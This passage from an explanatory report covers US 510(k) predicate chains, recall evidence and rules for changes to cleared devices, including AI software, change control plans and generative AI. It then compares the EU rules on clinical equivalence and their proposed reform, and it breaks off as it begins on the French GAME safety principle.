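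Recall figures seemed to support the institute. *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*, a systematic review, summarises a 2011 study by Zuckerman and colleagues of 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 that the FDA had classed as most serious. In 80 of them (71%) the device had been cleared through the 510(k) process, and in another eight (7%) it had been exempt from review. Thirteen of the 80 involved class III devices. Zuckerman and colleagues suggested that premarket approval might have exposed some of the faults sooner, though the trials might have been too small to detect them.

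The 71% is hard to interpret without knowing how many devices took each route. Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, followed every device that the FDA cleared or approved between 2008 and 2017, until the end of 2019.

| | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 28,246 | 310 |
| Devices with any recall | 10.7% | 27.1% |
| Devices with a class I recall | 0.8% | 5.2% |
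| Estimated chance of any recall within nine years | 12.6% | 32.0% |
| Estimated chance of a class I recall within nine years | 0.9% | 5.8% |

The 510(k) accounted for about 99% of the devices, so it would account for most recalls even if its devices were safer than the rest. Dubin and colleagues found other counting problems in earlier studies. Most ignored how long each device had been on the market and counted a device again each time its maker recalled it. Some probably counted supplements, which are changes to an approved device, as separate approved devices, which makes the recall rate after premarket approval look much lower. One earlier study counted nearly 6,000 approved devices in nine years, while Dubin and colleagues found 310 in ten years.

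Their figures do not show that the 510(k) is the better test, because the table compares different kinds of product under different degrees of scrutiny. Devices that need premarket approval are riskier by definition, and the FDA more often requires studies of them after approval, which may reveal more faults. The table does show that the raw share of recalls is not evidence that premarket approval would have prevented them.

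Defenders of the 510(k) can also point to the low rate of serious recalls. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* (Dhawan, Boric and colleagues, 2026) found recalls for 197 of 3,194 cleared devices (6.2%) and class I recalls for 11 (0.3%). But some devices have a higher risk than the average. If the JAMA study's ratio of 6.4 applied to the 0.8% in the table, about 5% of devices with recalled predicates would have a class I recall, about the same rate as for high-risk devices with premarket approval.

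Recalls also measure harm poorly. In a recall count, a little-used product counts as much as an implant in thousands of patients, and the count depends on people reporting faults. The FDA acknowledges that its adverse event database may be incomplete and inaccurate. The registries showed the harm from the ASR XL much more clearly than a recall count, because they recorded how many patients needed another operation.

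The strongest practical argument for keeping the 510(k) is the number of devices that depend on it. In the years that Dubin and colleagues studied, the FDA cleared an average of 2,825 devices a year and granted premarket approval to 31. If every cleared device needed premarket approval instead, the agency would have about 90 times as many new approvals to consider, and makers would have to pay much higher fees and fund clinical studies. Many useful devices of moderate risk would reach patients later, and some would never appear.

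Premarket approval also has weaknesses. Dubin and colleagues cite an earlier finding that only 27% of the studies behind approved cardiovascular devices were randomised. Rita Redberg, senior author on the ASR paper, told UCSF (2013) that devices need randomised trials as well as premarket approval. RAPS later reported on a study of 193 high-risk devices by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues at Yale, who found that most features of a device, its trials and its review did not predict recalls, and concluded that monitoring after approval is critical.

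Devices with premarket approval can also drift from their original design, because their makers change them through supplements, often with little or no clinical evidence. *Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional supplement per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. Medtronic had to recall its Sprint Fidelis heart lead because of a change it had made through a supplement. Replacing the 510(k) with premarket approval would therefore not stop changes from accumulating.

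This evidence supports stricter rules on predicates and more clinical data for implants better than it supports replacing the whole process. The hip case is strong evidence against relying on equivalence for permanent implants that combine untried features. The institute's objection is also logically sound for urinary catheters and powered wheelchairs, but the recall data give little reason to think that the process is harming patients who use them.

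### Predicate chains among AI devices

Some chains that began with other kinds of product now include machine learning software. *FDA-cleared artificial intelligence and machine learning-based medical devices* (2023), published in The Lancet Digital Health, mapped the predicates of AI devices that the FDA cleared from 2019 to 2021. More than a third of these devices had an immediate predicate that did not use AI.

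For instance, a program that measures a tumour by fixed rules might be the predicate for a neural network that does the same job. An engineer can work out from the rules where the program will fail, but the network's failures depend on the scans it learned from. The comparison therefore depends almost entirely on the test data.

*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* covers 155 AI devices that the FDA cleared through the 510(k) process in 2024. They had 141 different main predicates, of which 91 (64.5%) used AI themselves. Of the 141, 137 had also come through the 510(k) process and the other four through De Novo requests. Most of the new devices (81.3%) relied on a single predicate.

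These chains can also grow quickly. Among the 14 predicates used by more than one of the new devices, the median time from clearance to reuse was 1.4 years. At that pace, a chain would reach 20 generations in 28 years, while the 95 devices behind the ASR XL accumulated over more than five decades. A predicate that has been on sale for only 1.4 years has also had little time for rare faults to appear.

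The test data are often limited. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 AI devices that the FDA had listed by 2023, 668 of them cleared through the 510(k) pathway. Only 323 had a reported sample size, and the median among those was 300. Only six devices had a randomised trial, and 60 had an assessment of bias.

A sample of 300 is too small to rule out the kind of difference allowed in the toy calculation, as were the 100 head scans in the earlier example. If two programs each find 90% of the cases in separate sets of 300 diseased patients, their true detection rates could plausibly differ by almost five percentage points. Testing both programs on the same scans would narrow this range, and including healthy patients in the 300 would widen it.

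Recalls give only indirect evidence here. About three quarters of the 691 AI devices are in radiology, the only specialty in which Dubin and colleagues found a significantly higher risk of recall than in orthopaedics. Makers recalled 16.1% of radiology devices, but only six of the 3,565 cleared through the 510(k) pathway had a class I recall. A software patch can count as a recall, because recalls include corrections as well as withdrawals. Most devices in the study did not use AI, and the study ended before the FDA cleared most of the AI devices now in use.

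### Attempts to reform the choice of predicates

Congress and the FDA have tried to close the gaps one at a time. In 1990 Congress told the agency to set a schedule for moving the remaining class III device types to premarket approval. Twenty-two years later, 19 types, including metal-on-metal hips, could still go through the 510(k) process. A 2012 law made reclassification easier by letting the FDA do it by order instead of by full regulation.

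In November 2018, the FDA proposed to discourage the use of old predicates by publishing a list of cleared devices that relied on them, starting with predicates more than ten years old. It asked for public comment in January 2019 and later dropped the idea of targeting predicates by age alone. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device* (2023) explains that an older implant may have a long record of safe use, which a recent one cannot have. For software, a newer predicate may be better because it is more likely to have modern protection against cyberattacks. This reasoning is consistent with the JAMA finding on older predicates.

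Another reform aimed to avoid predicates altogether. In Citeline's *A No-Predicate 510(k) Future*, Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device centre, said an optional route without predicate comparisons would become the "pathway of choice" for many companies. That route became the performance-based pathway, in which makers must still name a predicate.

The 2023 document is a draft, issued on 7 September of that year with two others, on clinical data and on implants. It recommends that a maker first list every valid predicate and then choose among them by four criteria:

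- The maker of the predicate tested it by well-established methods, such as those in a standard that the FDA currently recognises.
- It still performs safely in use. The new maker should search the FDA's databases for injuries, deaths and malfunctions. If an infusion pump has frequent battery failures that seriously injure people, the maker should look for another predicate.
- It has no unresolved safety problem in its design or use. The FDA's example is the duodenoscope, a flexible instrument for examining the gut, which could spread infection between patients because the cleaning instructions were inadequate.
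- It has had no recall that stemmed from its design. A recall for a manufacturing error matters less, because a new maker copies the design and not the factory.

If no valid predicate meets these criteria, the maker may still use one that does not, but should explain how the new device addresses the known problems. The FDA also wants makers to describe their choice of predicate in the public summary, which would let outsiders check it.

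The draft is not binding and does not change the legal test. BioWorld, a trade publication, remarked that companies may see it as little more than an attempt to limit which devices they can cite. Its main weakness is that the criteria apply only to the predicate the maker names, not to earlier devices in the chain. For the ASR XL, a search for poor performance might have ruled out some of the immediate predicates. It would not necessarily have covered the three abandoned hips from before 1976, and none of the criteria addresses the ASR XL's combination of features, which no predicate had.

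The FDA has been slow to finish the draft. *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* places it on the "Under Construction" list, below the agency's priorities for that year and the documents it would publish if resources allowed. The drafts on implants and clinical data are on the same list. The FDA's top priorities for fiscal year 2027 include final guidance on AI-enabled devices, final guidance on surgical robots and draft guidance on generative AI, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). The robot guidance was also "Under Construction" in fiscal year 2026, but the FDA still published a draft of it in September 2026.

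## Which changes to a cleared device need a new review

After the FDA clears a device, its maker may fix a software fault, buy a sensor from a new supplier or retrain a neural network on more scans. Reviewing every such change would delay small repairs for months, but without any reviews a company could keep selling a product that no longer matched its clearance. Federal rules therefore require a new 510(k) for some changes and let makers market others under the old clearance.

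Under section 807.81(a)(3) of the FDA's regulations, a maker must file a new 510(k) for a change that "could significantly affect the safety or effectiveness of the device", such as a significant change in design, material, energy source or manufacturing process. A major change in intended use also requires a new 510(k). The maker cannot legally sell the changed version until the FDA clears it.

The word "could" makes this test broad, because a maker has to file if a significant effect is possible, even if its own tests find none. The effect may also be an improvement. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) explains that a change meant to significantly improve patients' results, or to remove a known danger, probably needs a new 510(k). The word "significantly" narrows the test, but the regulation sets no numerical threshold for it. The FDA admits that it and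 makers have sometimes read these words differently, but defends the loose wording as "essential flexibility" that lets it limit reviews to the changes that need them.

The FDA first published guidance on the wording in 1997. When it tried to replace that guidance in 2011, manufacturers objected that the number of submissions would rise sharply. In 2012 Congress withdrew the new document by legislation, a step the law firm Sidley (2017) calls extraordinary. The 2017 guidance keeps the basic content of the 1997 version, so the threshold that now applies to neural networks largely dates from before medical devices used them widely.

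### The questions a maker works through

For software, the FDA recommends these questions in order:

| Question about the change | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Does it only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect? | Document it | Go on |
| 2. Does it only bring the device back to the specification that the FDA last cleared? | Document it | Go on |
| 3a. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control? | New 510(k) | Go on |
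| 3b. Does it require a new or altered safeguard against serious harm? | New 510(k) | Go on |
| 4. Could it significantly affect clinical functions or performance tied to the intended use? | New 510(k) | Check other factors, then document it |

"New 510(k)" here means that the maker probably has to file one. Serious harm means death, permanent impairment or an injury that needs professional treatment. Engineers usually assess risk by combining the severity of a harm with its probability, but traditional statistics cannot give the probability of a software failure, because software faults are systematic and the same conditions produce the same failure every time. When a maker cannot estimate the probability of harm, the FDA recommends judging by severity alone. A software fault that could kill a patient then counts as serious, however rare the maker believes it to be.

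The other factors cover changes that look harmless because the device is supposed to work as before. For example, a maker that rewrites a core algorithm from scratch may need a new 510(k) even if the performance claims and known risks stay the same, because the rewrite may affect performance indirectly. The maker does routine testing after answering the questions. If a test gives an unexpected result, the maker goes back to the first question, but good results cannot overturn a finding that the change could have a significant effect.

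At each change, the maker compares the device with the version the FDA last cleared, not with the version just before the change. Suppose each of five updates delays a monitor's alarm by 0.2 seconds. Each update looks trivial beside the previous version, but the fifth leaves the alarm a full second slower than in the cleared version, and the maker has to assess that whole second. This comparison prevents the kind of drift that builds up along a predicate chain, but only between clearances, because a slower version becomes the new baseline once the FDA clears it.

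### A security patch, an alarm threshold and a retrained classifier

Suppose the maker of a networked bedside monitor finds a weakness that would let an intruder read the monitor's settings, and changes the software only to close it. If the maker's analysis finds no other effect, the answer to question 1 is yes, and the maker can record the change and send out the patch. If the patch also encrypts the link to the nurses' station and delays every alarm by two seconds, the change has a second effect and the maker has to go on to the later questions.

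The same monitor sounds an alarm when a patient's blood oxygen saturation falls below 90%. Nurses complain of false alarms, so the maker lowers the threshold to 88%. Because this changes an alarm that protects patients from serious harm, the maker probably needs a new 510(k) under question 3b, if question 3a has not already required one.

The FDA gives two examples involving a surgical robot that stops when two position sensors disagree by more than a set amount. In the first, the maker lets the tip of the instrument travel further before the robot stops. The maker's own analysis finds the wider limit safe, but the change still needs a new 510(k) because the cleared device relied on the old limit to prevent serious harm. In the second, the maker adjusts the thresholds so that the robot calculates movement better and stops less often without cause. The tip stays within the cleared limit, so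 the change passes question 3b.

The third case is the program that moves head scans with suspected bleeding to the top of a radiologist's queue. Its maker retrains the neural network on 50,000 more scans. The answer to question 3 is arguable. A missed bleed can kill, but the radiologist still reads every scan eventually, and the maker could call that an adequate safeguard. Question 4 gives a stronger reason for a new review, because retraining could change the share of bleeds the program detects, which is the performance its users depend on. The FDA also calls for a new review when a maker enhances the algorithm an intensive care monitor uses to detect dangerous heart rhythms.

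An update can leave the detection rate in a maker's tests unchanged and still change the results for individual patients. Suppose each version finds 270 of 300 known bleeds. If the 30 patients missed by one version are all different from the 30 missed by the other, the update changes the result for 60 people. None of the FDA's worked examples from 2017 involves a retrained model. The closest comparison is with the rewritten core algorithm, since retraining can adjust every numerical weight in a network.

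### What an inspection can catch

The maker answers all these questions itself. If it decides that it need not file, it records the change and the reasons for its decision, without telling the FDA at the time. The FDA learns of some of these changes later, because a maker that files a 510(k) for another reason should also describe earlier changes to anything its original submission covered, such as the warnings on the label. The rest stay in the company's records, which it must show to an FDA investigator on request. The FDA relies on its quality system rules, which require makers to check, approve and document every design change whether or not they file.

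An investigator can find a missing record, an unexpected test result that nobody followed up, or a product that does more than its clearance covers. MedTech Intelligence quotes an FDA letter to a company whose device had more operating modes than the six in its 510(k). The FDA called the added modes a major change in intended use, for which the company had no clearance.

A hazard the maker never thought of is much harder to find, because the file lists only the hazards the maker identified. In a 510(k), a reviewer at least reads that list before the product goes on sale, whereas an inspection comes afterwards, when patients may already be using the changed device.

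The maker also has a reason to decide that no filing is needed, since filing requires a fee and takes several months, but the risk of enforcement is a reason to file. Nobody outside the company sees most of these decisions, so it is hard to know which incentive is usually stronger.

### Approving future versions in advance

Filing for each significant change works poorly for software that improves by retraining. A company that retrained its model every three months would have the next version ready before the FDA had decided on the previous one. A special 510(k), which has a 30-day target, would help only where established methods can test the change.

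A maker can instead submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. The plan specifies changes that would normally need a new 510(k), and if the FDA authorises it, the maker can make those changes without filing again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and the first plans appeared as early as 2020, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress gave the plans a statutory basis only in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, covering devices that need a 510(k) or premarket approval.

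The details are in FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which covers devices that use AI. The agency reissued this guidance on 18 August 2025, a date given in National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025). The FDA's August 2025 edition keeps the same three parts of a plan:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the device should have afterwards. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether a person or the software itself will make the change, and whether every copy will change in the same way.
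- The modification protocol sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the pass marks, fixed in advance.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the testing will control the risks.

One of the FDA's examples is software that monitors the vital signs of intensive care patients and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The maker plans to retrain it to reduce false alarms. Under the protocol, the false alarm rate must fall significantly, and the share of real emergencies detected may not be more than a fixed margin below the original version's. If the retrained model passes, the maker updates the labelling, tells users and releases it.

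In a second scenario, the retrained model can also predict instability before it starts. Although this improves the device, the maker needs a new submission before claiming the ability, because the plan contained no method for testing predictions. The FDA sets similar limits for software that analyses photographs of skin lesions. Its maker may add new smartphones whose cameras meet the specification in the plan, but the plan does not cover a heat-sensing camera or a version for patients to use without a doctor.

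A plan can generally cover changes that improve performance on the same kind of data, changes that add new sources of input, and some adjustments for a particular group of patients within the original population. The device must keep its intended use and remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

### How a plan differs from a comparison with a predicate

An ordinary 510(k) covers a finished device, but when it includes a predetermined change control plan, reviewers also judge future versions. Those versions have no test results yet, so reviewers examine the limits on what may change and the method the maker will use to accept or reject each new version. The maker produces the evidence for each update later, and the FDA does not intend to re-examine updates that followed the plan when the maker next files a submission.

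In the FDA's example, each update is compared with the original version, so small losses cannot accumulate from one update to the next. Suppose the original monitor detects 90% of emergencies and the margin is two percentage points. The tenth update then has to meet the same 88% limit as the first. If the maker compared each update with the one before, ten updates could in principle lower the rate to 70%. In this respect the plan works like the fixed criteria of the performance-based pathway, and it protects against drift better than a chain of separate clearances.

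Repeated testing can weaken that protection. Suppose a maker tests 20 retrained models, none of them really better than the original, and each has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If those chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Reusing the same test scans can also bias the results, because developers gradually learn which models do well on them. The FDA therefore recommends keeping the test data away from the developers and generally collecting them at different hospitals from the training data. It does not require fresh data for every update, but a maker that plans to use a test set several times should explain how it will prevent bias.

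Section 515C also requires a competitor that names an updated device as a predicate to compare its own product with the version the FDA cleared, before any changes under the plan. The updated version can serve as a predicate only after the FDA clears it in a later submission. If the original maker has raised its device's detection rate from 90% to 95% under its plan, a competitor still has to match only the 90%, even if no hospital uses that version any more.

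A plan is binding on the device's maker. Releasing an update that failed the plan's protocol would generally make the device adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA could seek a seizure or an injunction. The maker may always decide not to use the plan, or file a new 510(k) instead. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new submission. If reviewers cannot resolve their objections to a plan, they may clear the device without it.

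The hardest plans to assess are those for models that update themselves or adapt to each hospital. The FDA will consider both. For automatic updates, it suggests that makers limit how far the model may change, and it recommends discussing such plans with the agency before filing. In one of its examples, the maker of software that recommends ventilator settings retrains it for patients with a particular disorder at different sites. If 40 hospitals each had their own version, one clearance would cover 40 slightly different devices, each with few patients to test it on. The pooled results could look good even if one hospital's version performed poorly, so a reviewer would have to be confident in the protocol to accept such a plan.

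### What the device counts leave out

About 97% of the AI devices that the FDA had listed by 2023 were cleared through the 510(k) pathway, and the list has since grown to more than 1,300 devices. Most of the submissions with change control plans that the FDA had reviewed by the end of 2024 were for devices that use machine learning.

These totals count authorisations, so they don't show how many versions are in use or how often makers tested updates on new data. A device with a plan may have had one update since clearance or a dozen, and a device without one may have had many that its maker judged too small to report. The FDA recommends that makers with a plan describe each significant update in the labelling, including its test data and current performance, and summarise the plan in the public record of the clearance. If companies did this consistently, outsiders could at least check the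 updates made under plans. Given how sparsely makers reported sample sizes in past clearances, there is little reason to expect this without a firmer requirement.

More devices may soon have predetermined change control plans, because the FDA made final guidance on plans for all medical devices a top priority for fiscal year 2026. According to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*, the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has published its own guidance on plans for software, aiming to bring national rules closer together.

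### Generative models

A plan works when the maker can say in advance what will change and how to test it. Both are difficult with generative models, which produce text or images in response to open-ended requests. MedTech Dive reported that, as of September 2026, no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way, so the FDA still has time to choose an approach before it has many such products to review.

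On 18 August 2026 the FDA released a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The paper contains 26 questions for the public (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*) and has received more than 500 comments (RAPS, *GenAI*).

The paper outlines a possible way of ranking risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting by itself, and by how much harm a wrong output could cause. To evaluate devices before sale, the FDA borrows loosely from the way medical schools train and assess doctors. A device would first pass a set of benchmarks, and the maker would then confirm its performance in clinical use. This "competency assessment" would judge how well the device does its job, with no obvious role for a predicate. Covington nevertheless expects the FDA to keep its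 existing standard of evidence, and notes that the agency has not explained how this ranking relates to the three device classes.

The paper also bears on the modification test. Many generative devices will run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that another company trains and supplies. The test in section 807.81(a)(3) depends on the maker knowing when it is about to change its device. If the supplier replaces the model without notice, the device may behave differently although its maker has done nothing, and the maker cannot work through the questions for a change it doesn't know about. A plan would not help much either, because the maker cannot describe in advance what another company will do.

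According to Covington's summary, the FDA's position is that the device maker must evaluate the finished device, whoever supplies the model. The agency asks how makers could detect and respond to a supplier's updates, for example through contracts or technical controls. The simplest control would be for the maker to keep using one fixed version of the model and treat any switch to another version as its own change to the device, so that the existing test would apply again. The FDA also suggests that suppliers could voluntarily file information about their models with the agency, which device makers could then cite in their submissions with the supplier's permission.

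The FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Monitoring would catch some failures that no test set contains, and a model that can answer almost any question will always have such failures. But some patients would be harmed before monitoring found the failures, as happened with the ASR hip, and a wrong answer from a chatbot is harder to trace than a second hip operation. Closer monitoring is therefore better as an addition to testing before sale than as a replacement for it, at least where a wrong output could seriously injure someone.

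## Clinical equivalence in European medical device law

In the United States, a finding of equivalence is enough to put a moderate-risk device on the market. In European Union law, equivalence only lets a manufacturer use clinical data from another device as evidence about its own. The manufacturer must still show that its device meets the EU's general safety and performance requirements. For most devices, a notified body, which is an independent and usually private organisation that certifies products, must also agree that the device meets them before the manufacturer may apply the CE mark and start selling.

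The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017) took effect in May 2021. Article 61 requires manufacturers to carry out a clinical evaluation, a documented review of the evidence that the device is safe and performs as intended. That evidence can come from a clinical investigation (a study of the device in patients) or from published studies and clinical experience of an equivalent device. Annex XIV sets the test for equivalence, and national regulators explain how to apply it in the Medical Device Coordination Group's non-binding guidance, *Clinical Evaluation* (2020).

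Unlike the 510(k), this arrangement tests whether the reference device is acceptably safe. An American maker can rely on the FDA's earlier finding that the predicate is safe. A European maker must identify all the clinical data on the equivalent device, favourable and unfavourable, and show that they are good enough to support the new one. If a company had claimed equivalence to the ASR hip, the high revision rates in the registries would have counted against its own product.

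The new device must also be equivalent to the device that the borrowed data come from, which limits how long chains of equivalence can grow. Suppose device B reached the market on clinical data from device A, and the maker of device C wants to rely on B. If B has no clinical data of its own, the maker must show that C is equivalent to A, a comparison the 510(k) does not require.

### The three criteria

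A maker has to show technical, biological and clinical equivalence together. Some characteristics must be the same in both devices, and others need only be similar:

| | Must be the same | Must be similar |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | | Design; conditions of use; specifications and properties, including software algorithms; method of deployment; principles of operation and critical performance requirements |
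| Biological | Materials or substances; the tissues or body fluids they touch | Kind and duration of contact; release of substances, including breakdown products |
| Clinical | Medical condition or purpose; site in the body; kind of user | Severity and stage of disease; patients' age, anatomy and physiology; critical performance |

"Similar" means there would be no clinically significant difference in safety or clinical performance. The regulation sets no numerical threshold, so the manufacturer must justify its judgement scientifically, for example from published clinical data or recognised standards.

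The biological criterion requires the same materials but only similar release of substances, because manufacturing can alter a material. Two catheters made of the same plastic may release different amounts of a chemical if one manufacturer's process stressed the plastic more. The Medical Device Coordination Group therefore wants manufacturers to compare the finished devices as well as the raw materials. Earlier European guidance allowed similar materials in minor components and in devices that touch only intact skin, but the 2017 regulation has no such exceptions.

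The requirement that both devices have the same kind of user distinguishes professionals from lay people. A blood pump may have a good record with nurses in hospital, but that record may be weak evidence of how well patients will manage it at home.

Unlike the French principle, which requires a new system to be at least as safe as the old one, the European test generally rules out clinically significant differences between devices, even improvements, because they make the old device's data a worse guide to the new one. The guidance allows an exception if a maker changed a device to solve a particular safety or performance problem, provided that this improvement is the only clinically significant difference and the change brings no additional risk.

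A manufacturer may name several equivalent devices, but each must meet all three criteria on its own. The manufacturer may not combine the design of one device with the material of another, although the FDA allows this when the devices share an intended use. This rule would have excluded the kind of argument that supported the ASR hip. The guidance allows a narrow exception for systems of nearly independent devices, if the manufacturer already sells a comparable system and can show that the parts do not affect one another.

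The guidance also addresses small differences that add up. Its model table has a row for each characteristic, where the maker marks yes or no for whether the difference is clinically significant. If the maker finds more than one minor difference, it must also explain whether the differences could be clinically significant together, even if each row is marked "no".

### Comparing software

Software algorithms are among the technical properties that must be similar, whether the software runs a physical device or is itself the device. Manufacturers compare the algorithms' intended purpose, clinical performance and "functional principle". They do not have to compare the code if they developed their own to international standards for safe design and validation. Software that only configures a device, for example by setting the screen layout, may differ if the manufacturer can show that this does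 not harm safety, usability or performance.

The guidance does not define "functional principle" or mention training data. Two programs might look for bleeding in head scans, one using rules that engineers wrote and the other a neural network. Both pick out bleeds from the brightness of the image, so an assessor who described the principle broadly could accept the comparison, but one who described it more narrowly would reject it because the programs work differently. Two neural networks would pass more easily, although they may miss bleeds in different patients if their makers trained them on different scans. FDA reviewers face the same difficulty when they decide how broadly to phrase a question about new technology.

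Similar clinical performance is the better safeguard here, but showing it requires test results for both programs. A company that has already tested its own program on hundreds of suitable scans has direct evidence about it and less need for a competitor's data. Equivalence is more useful for an implant, because direct evidence may take years to collect.

The data must also come from a defined version of the equivalent device. If a published study tested version 2 of a program and hospitals now use version 5, the maker of the new device has to compare its product with version 2. Software makers may struggle to do this, because a competitor has little reason to publish technical details of a version it no longer sells.

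### Access to a competitor's technical file

Any manufacturer that claims equivalence must have sufficient access to data on the other device. The rules are strictest for implantable devices and for class III, the highest of the EU's four risk classes. Makers of these devices must normally run a clinical investigation, but they can avoid one if the new device is a modification of their own marketed product and equivalent to it.

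A maker that wants to claim equivalence to a competitor's implant or class III device needs a contract giving it full, ongoing access to the competitor's technical documentation. The competitor's clinical evaluation must also have complied with the 2017 regulation, which rules out devices certified only under the older directives. Makers of many older devices have until the end of 2027 or 2028 to obtain new certificates, so some devices with long clinical records are not yet available for comparison.

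Much of the need for access comes from the criteria. A journal article may report how many patients needed a second operation, but it seldom gives the exact composition of a coating or what the finished implant releases into the body. Without those details, a maker cannot show that two implants use the same materials. Ongoing access also lets the maker check later whether the competitor has changed the product.

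Another reason is that Europe divides reviews among many organisations. FDA reviewers can consult the agency's own files on a predicate, but in Europe 51 notified bodies certify devices under the regulation, and the one assessing a new implant may never have seen the competitor's file.

A manufacturer gains little from signing such a contract, which would disclose its design to a competitor and save that competitor the cost of a trial. According to Mondaq's *From complexity to clarity*, a legal commentary, makers of implants and class III devices could in practice no longer rely on equivalence under the regulation, unless they compared the new device with one of their own or had a contract.

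The Medical Device Coordination Group's *MDCG 2023-7* (2023) sets out when no contract is necessary. The exceptions include modifications of a maker's own device and certain well-established products, such as sutures and staples. Makers of lower-risk devices do not need a contract either. They may also use data from a device without a CE mark, such as one sold only in the United States, if they have enough access to the data, the studies followed international guidelines and the results apply to European patients.

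### A knee implant that would fail in Europe

An FDA example shows how far the US and European systems differ. The FDA can clear a hypothetical knee implant with coating X by comparison with an older one that has coating A.

In Europe, the older knee implant with coating A fails the biological criterion because the patient's bone would touch a different material. Good laboratory results would not change this, since the materials must be the same. The older hip implant with coating X has the right material but fails the clinical criterion because it is used at a different site in the body. The maker cannot combine the two, so it has no equivalent device and would ordinarily have to run a clinical investigation. This applies even if the maker produces both older implants, because the exemption for modified products also depends on equivalence.

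A maker that cannot show equivalence may still use data from similar devices to identify hazards, choose what a trial should measure or set an acceptable rate of complications. For example, if patients with the hip had reacted badly to coating X, the knee's maker would know to look for the same reaction.

Under the guidance, a maker may not claim that a catheter coated with heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is equivalent to an otherwise identical catheter without the drug. The maker of the drug-free catheter also may not claim that it is equivalent to the coated one.

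The European result is more cautious, but whether it protects patients better depends on the trial that follows. A short study could detect an early reaction to the coating but would probably miss an implant that loosens after six years. The strongest argument for the European rule is that it requires a study of the new combination in patients.

### Better evidence and fewer devices

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) draws on an evaluation of the 2017 regulation and its counterpart for laboratory tests. The evaluation found that stricter rules on clinical evidence, certification and the supervision of notified bodies are making devices safer and the system more transparent. It also found that incomplete or unevenly assessed clinical evidence makes it harder to show that the rules are meeting their safety goals. The claimed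 benefit is plausible but less well measured than the revision rates in a joint registry.

The drawbacks are easier to see. Very few notified bodies were ready when the regulation took effect, and both new and existing devices needed certificates under it. To avoid shortages, the EU postponed the deadlines several times. Some makers stopped selling devices for small groups of patients because recertification cost more than the products could earn. The evaluation found fewer innovative and niche devices available, which can harm patients who have no alternative. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, also lists unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks among its findings.

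These problems come from the regulation as a whole, and the evaluation does not show how many of them the equivalence rules caused. The contract probably matters most to small companies, which make up about 90% of the industry and can least afford a trial. Companies and business associations sent 260 of the 427 submissions (61%) to the consultation on the reform, and consumer organisations sent one.

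### The proposal to loosen the equivalence rules

On 16 December 2025 the European Commission proposed to remove the access contract, which would let a maker rely on a competitor's implant or class III device without the competitor's consent. The competitor's original clinical evaluation would still have to comply with the regulation, and the maker would have to give the notified body clear evidence of this. The proposal also calls for changes to the equivalence criteria and would let the Commission amend Annex XIV, which contains them, without a new law each time.

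Lawyers disagree about how much would change. According to Mondaq, makers would probably be able to use equivalence in more circumstances. Solicitors Journal's *EU moves to reset medical devices regulation* points out that makers would still need sufficient access to the underlying data and have to show all three kinds of equivalence, so claims might not become much easier. Both views can be right for different products. A company can buy a competitor's bone screw, measure it and analyse the metal, but it cannot recover a neural network's training data or a complex implant's manufacturing history in the same way.

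Other parts of the proposal would reduce the need for data from equivalent devices. Makers could more readily rely on laboratory tests and computer simulation alone, but the general requirement for clinical investigations of high-risk devices would remain. Certain older devices for rare conditions could stay on sale without a new assessment if an expert panel confirmed their status. This addresses the loss of niche products more directly than a looser equivalence test would.

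The proposal would also let a notified body and a manufacturer agree on a predetermined change control plan for software, much like the plans the FDA authorises. Most requirements of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act would no longer apply directly to medical devices, although the Commission could write similar requirements into the device rules.

The Commission estimates that its simplifications would together save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out an impact assessment, which could have compared those savings with any added risk to patients.

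Member states have broadly supported the plan. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records general support for the changes on clinical evidence. Several governments were wary of the combined effect of so many simplifications, and several questioned the Commission's new powers to amend annexes. National health ministers have since agreed a common position, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU-Staaten einigen sich auf gemeinsame Position*. In *Medizinprodukte*, the TÜV-Verband, which represents German inspection companies, welcomes progress on the reform but warns that fewer independent checks would leave safety gaps. Some of its members earn money from those checks.

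RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's text. In June the Parliament was aiming to vote on its position in early 2027. It and the member states must then agree on a final text. Until the new rules take effect, a maker that wants to claim equivalence to a competitor's implant still needs a signed agreement with that competitor.

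## How the GAME principle works for French metros and tramways

The builder of a French tramway has to match a level of safety and may do so with a design unlike anything already running, whereas a European device maker that claims equivalence has to match another product in its materials, design and use. Under Article 3 of the French government's 2017 decree, the overall safety of a new or modified system must be at least equivalent to either the existing level of safety, adjusted for changes in good practice, or the level that comparable systems or subsystems achieve, judged in light of their operating feedback.

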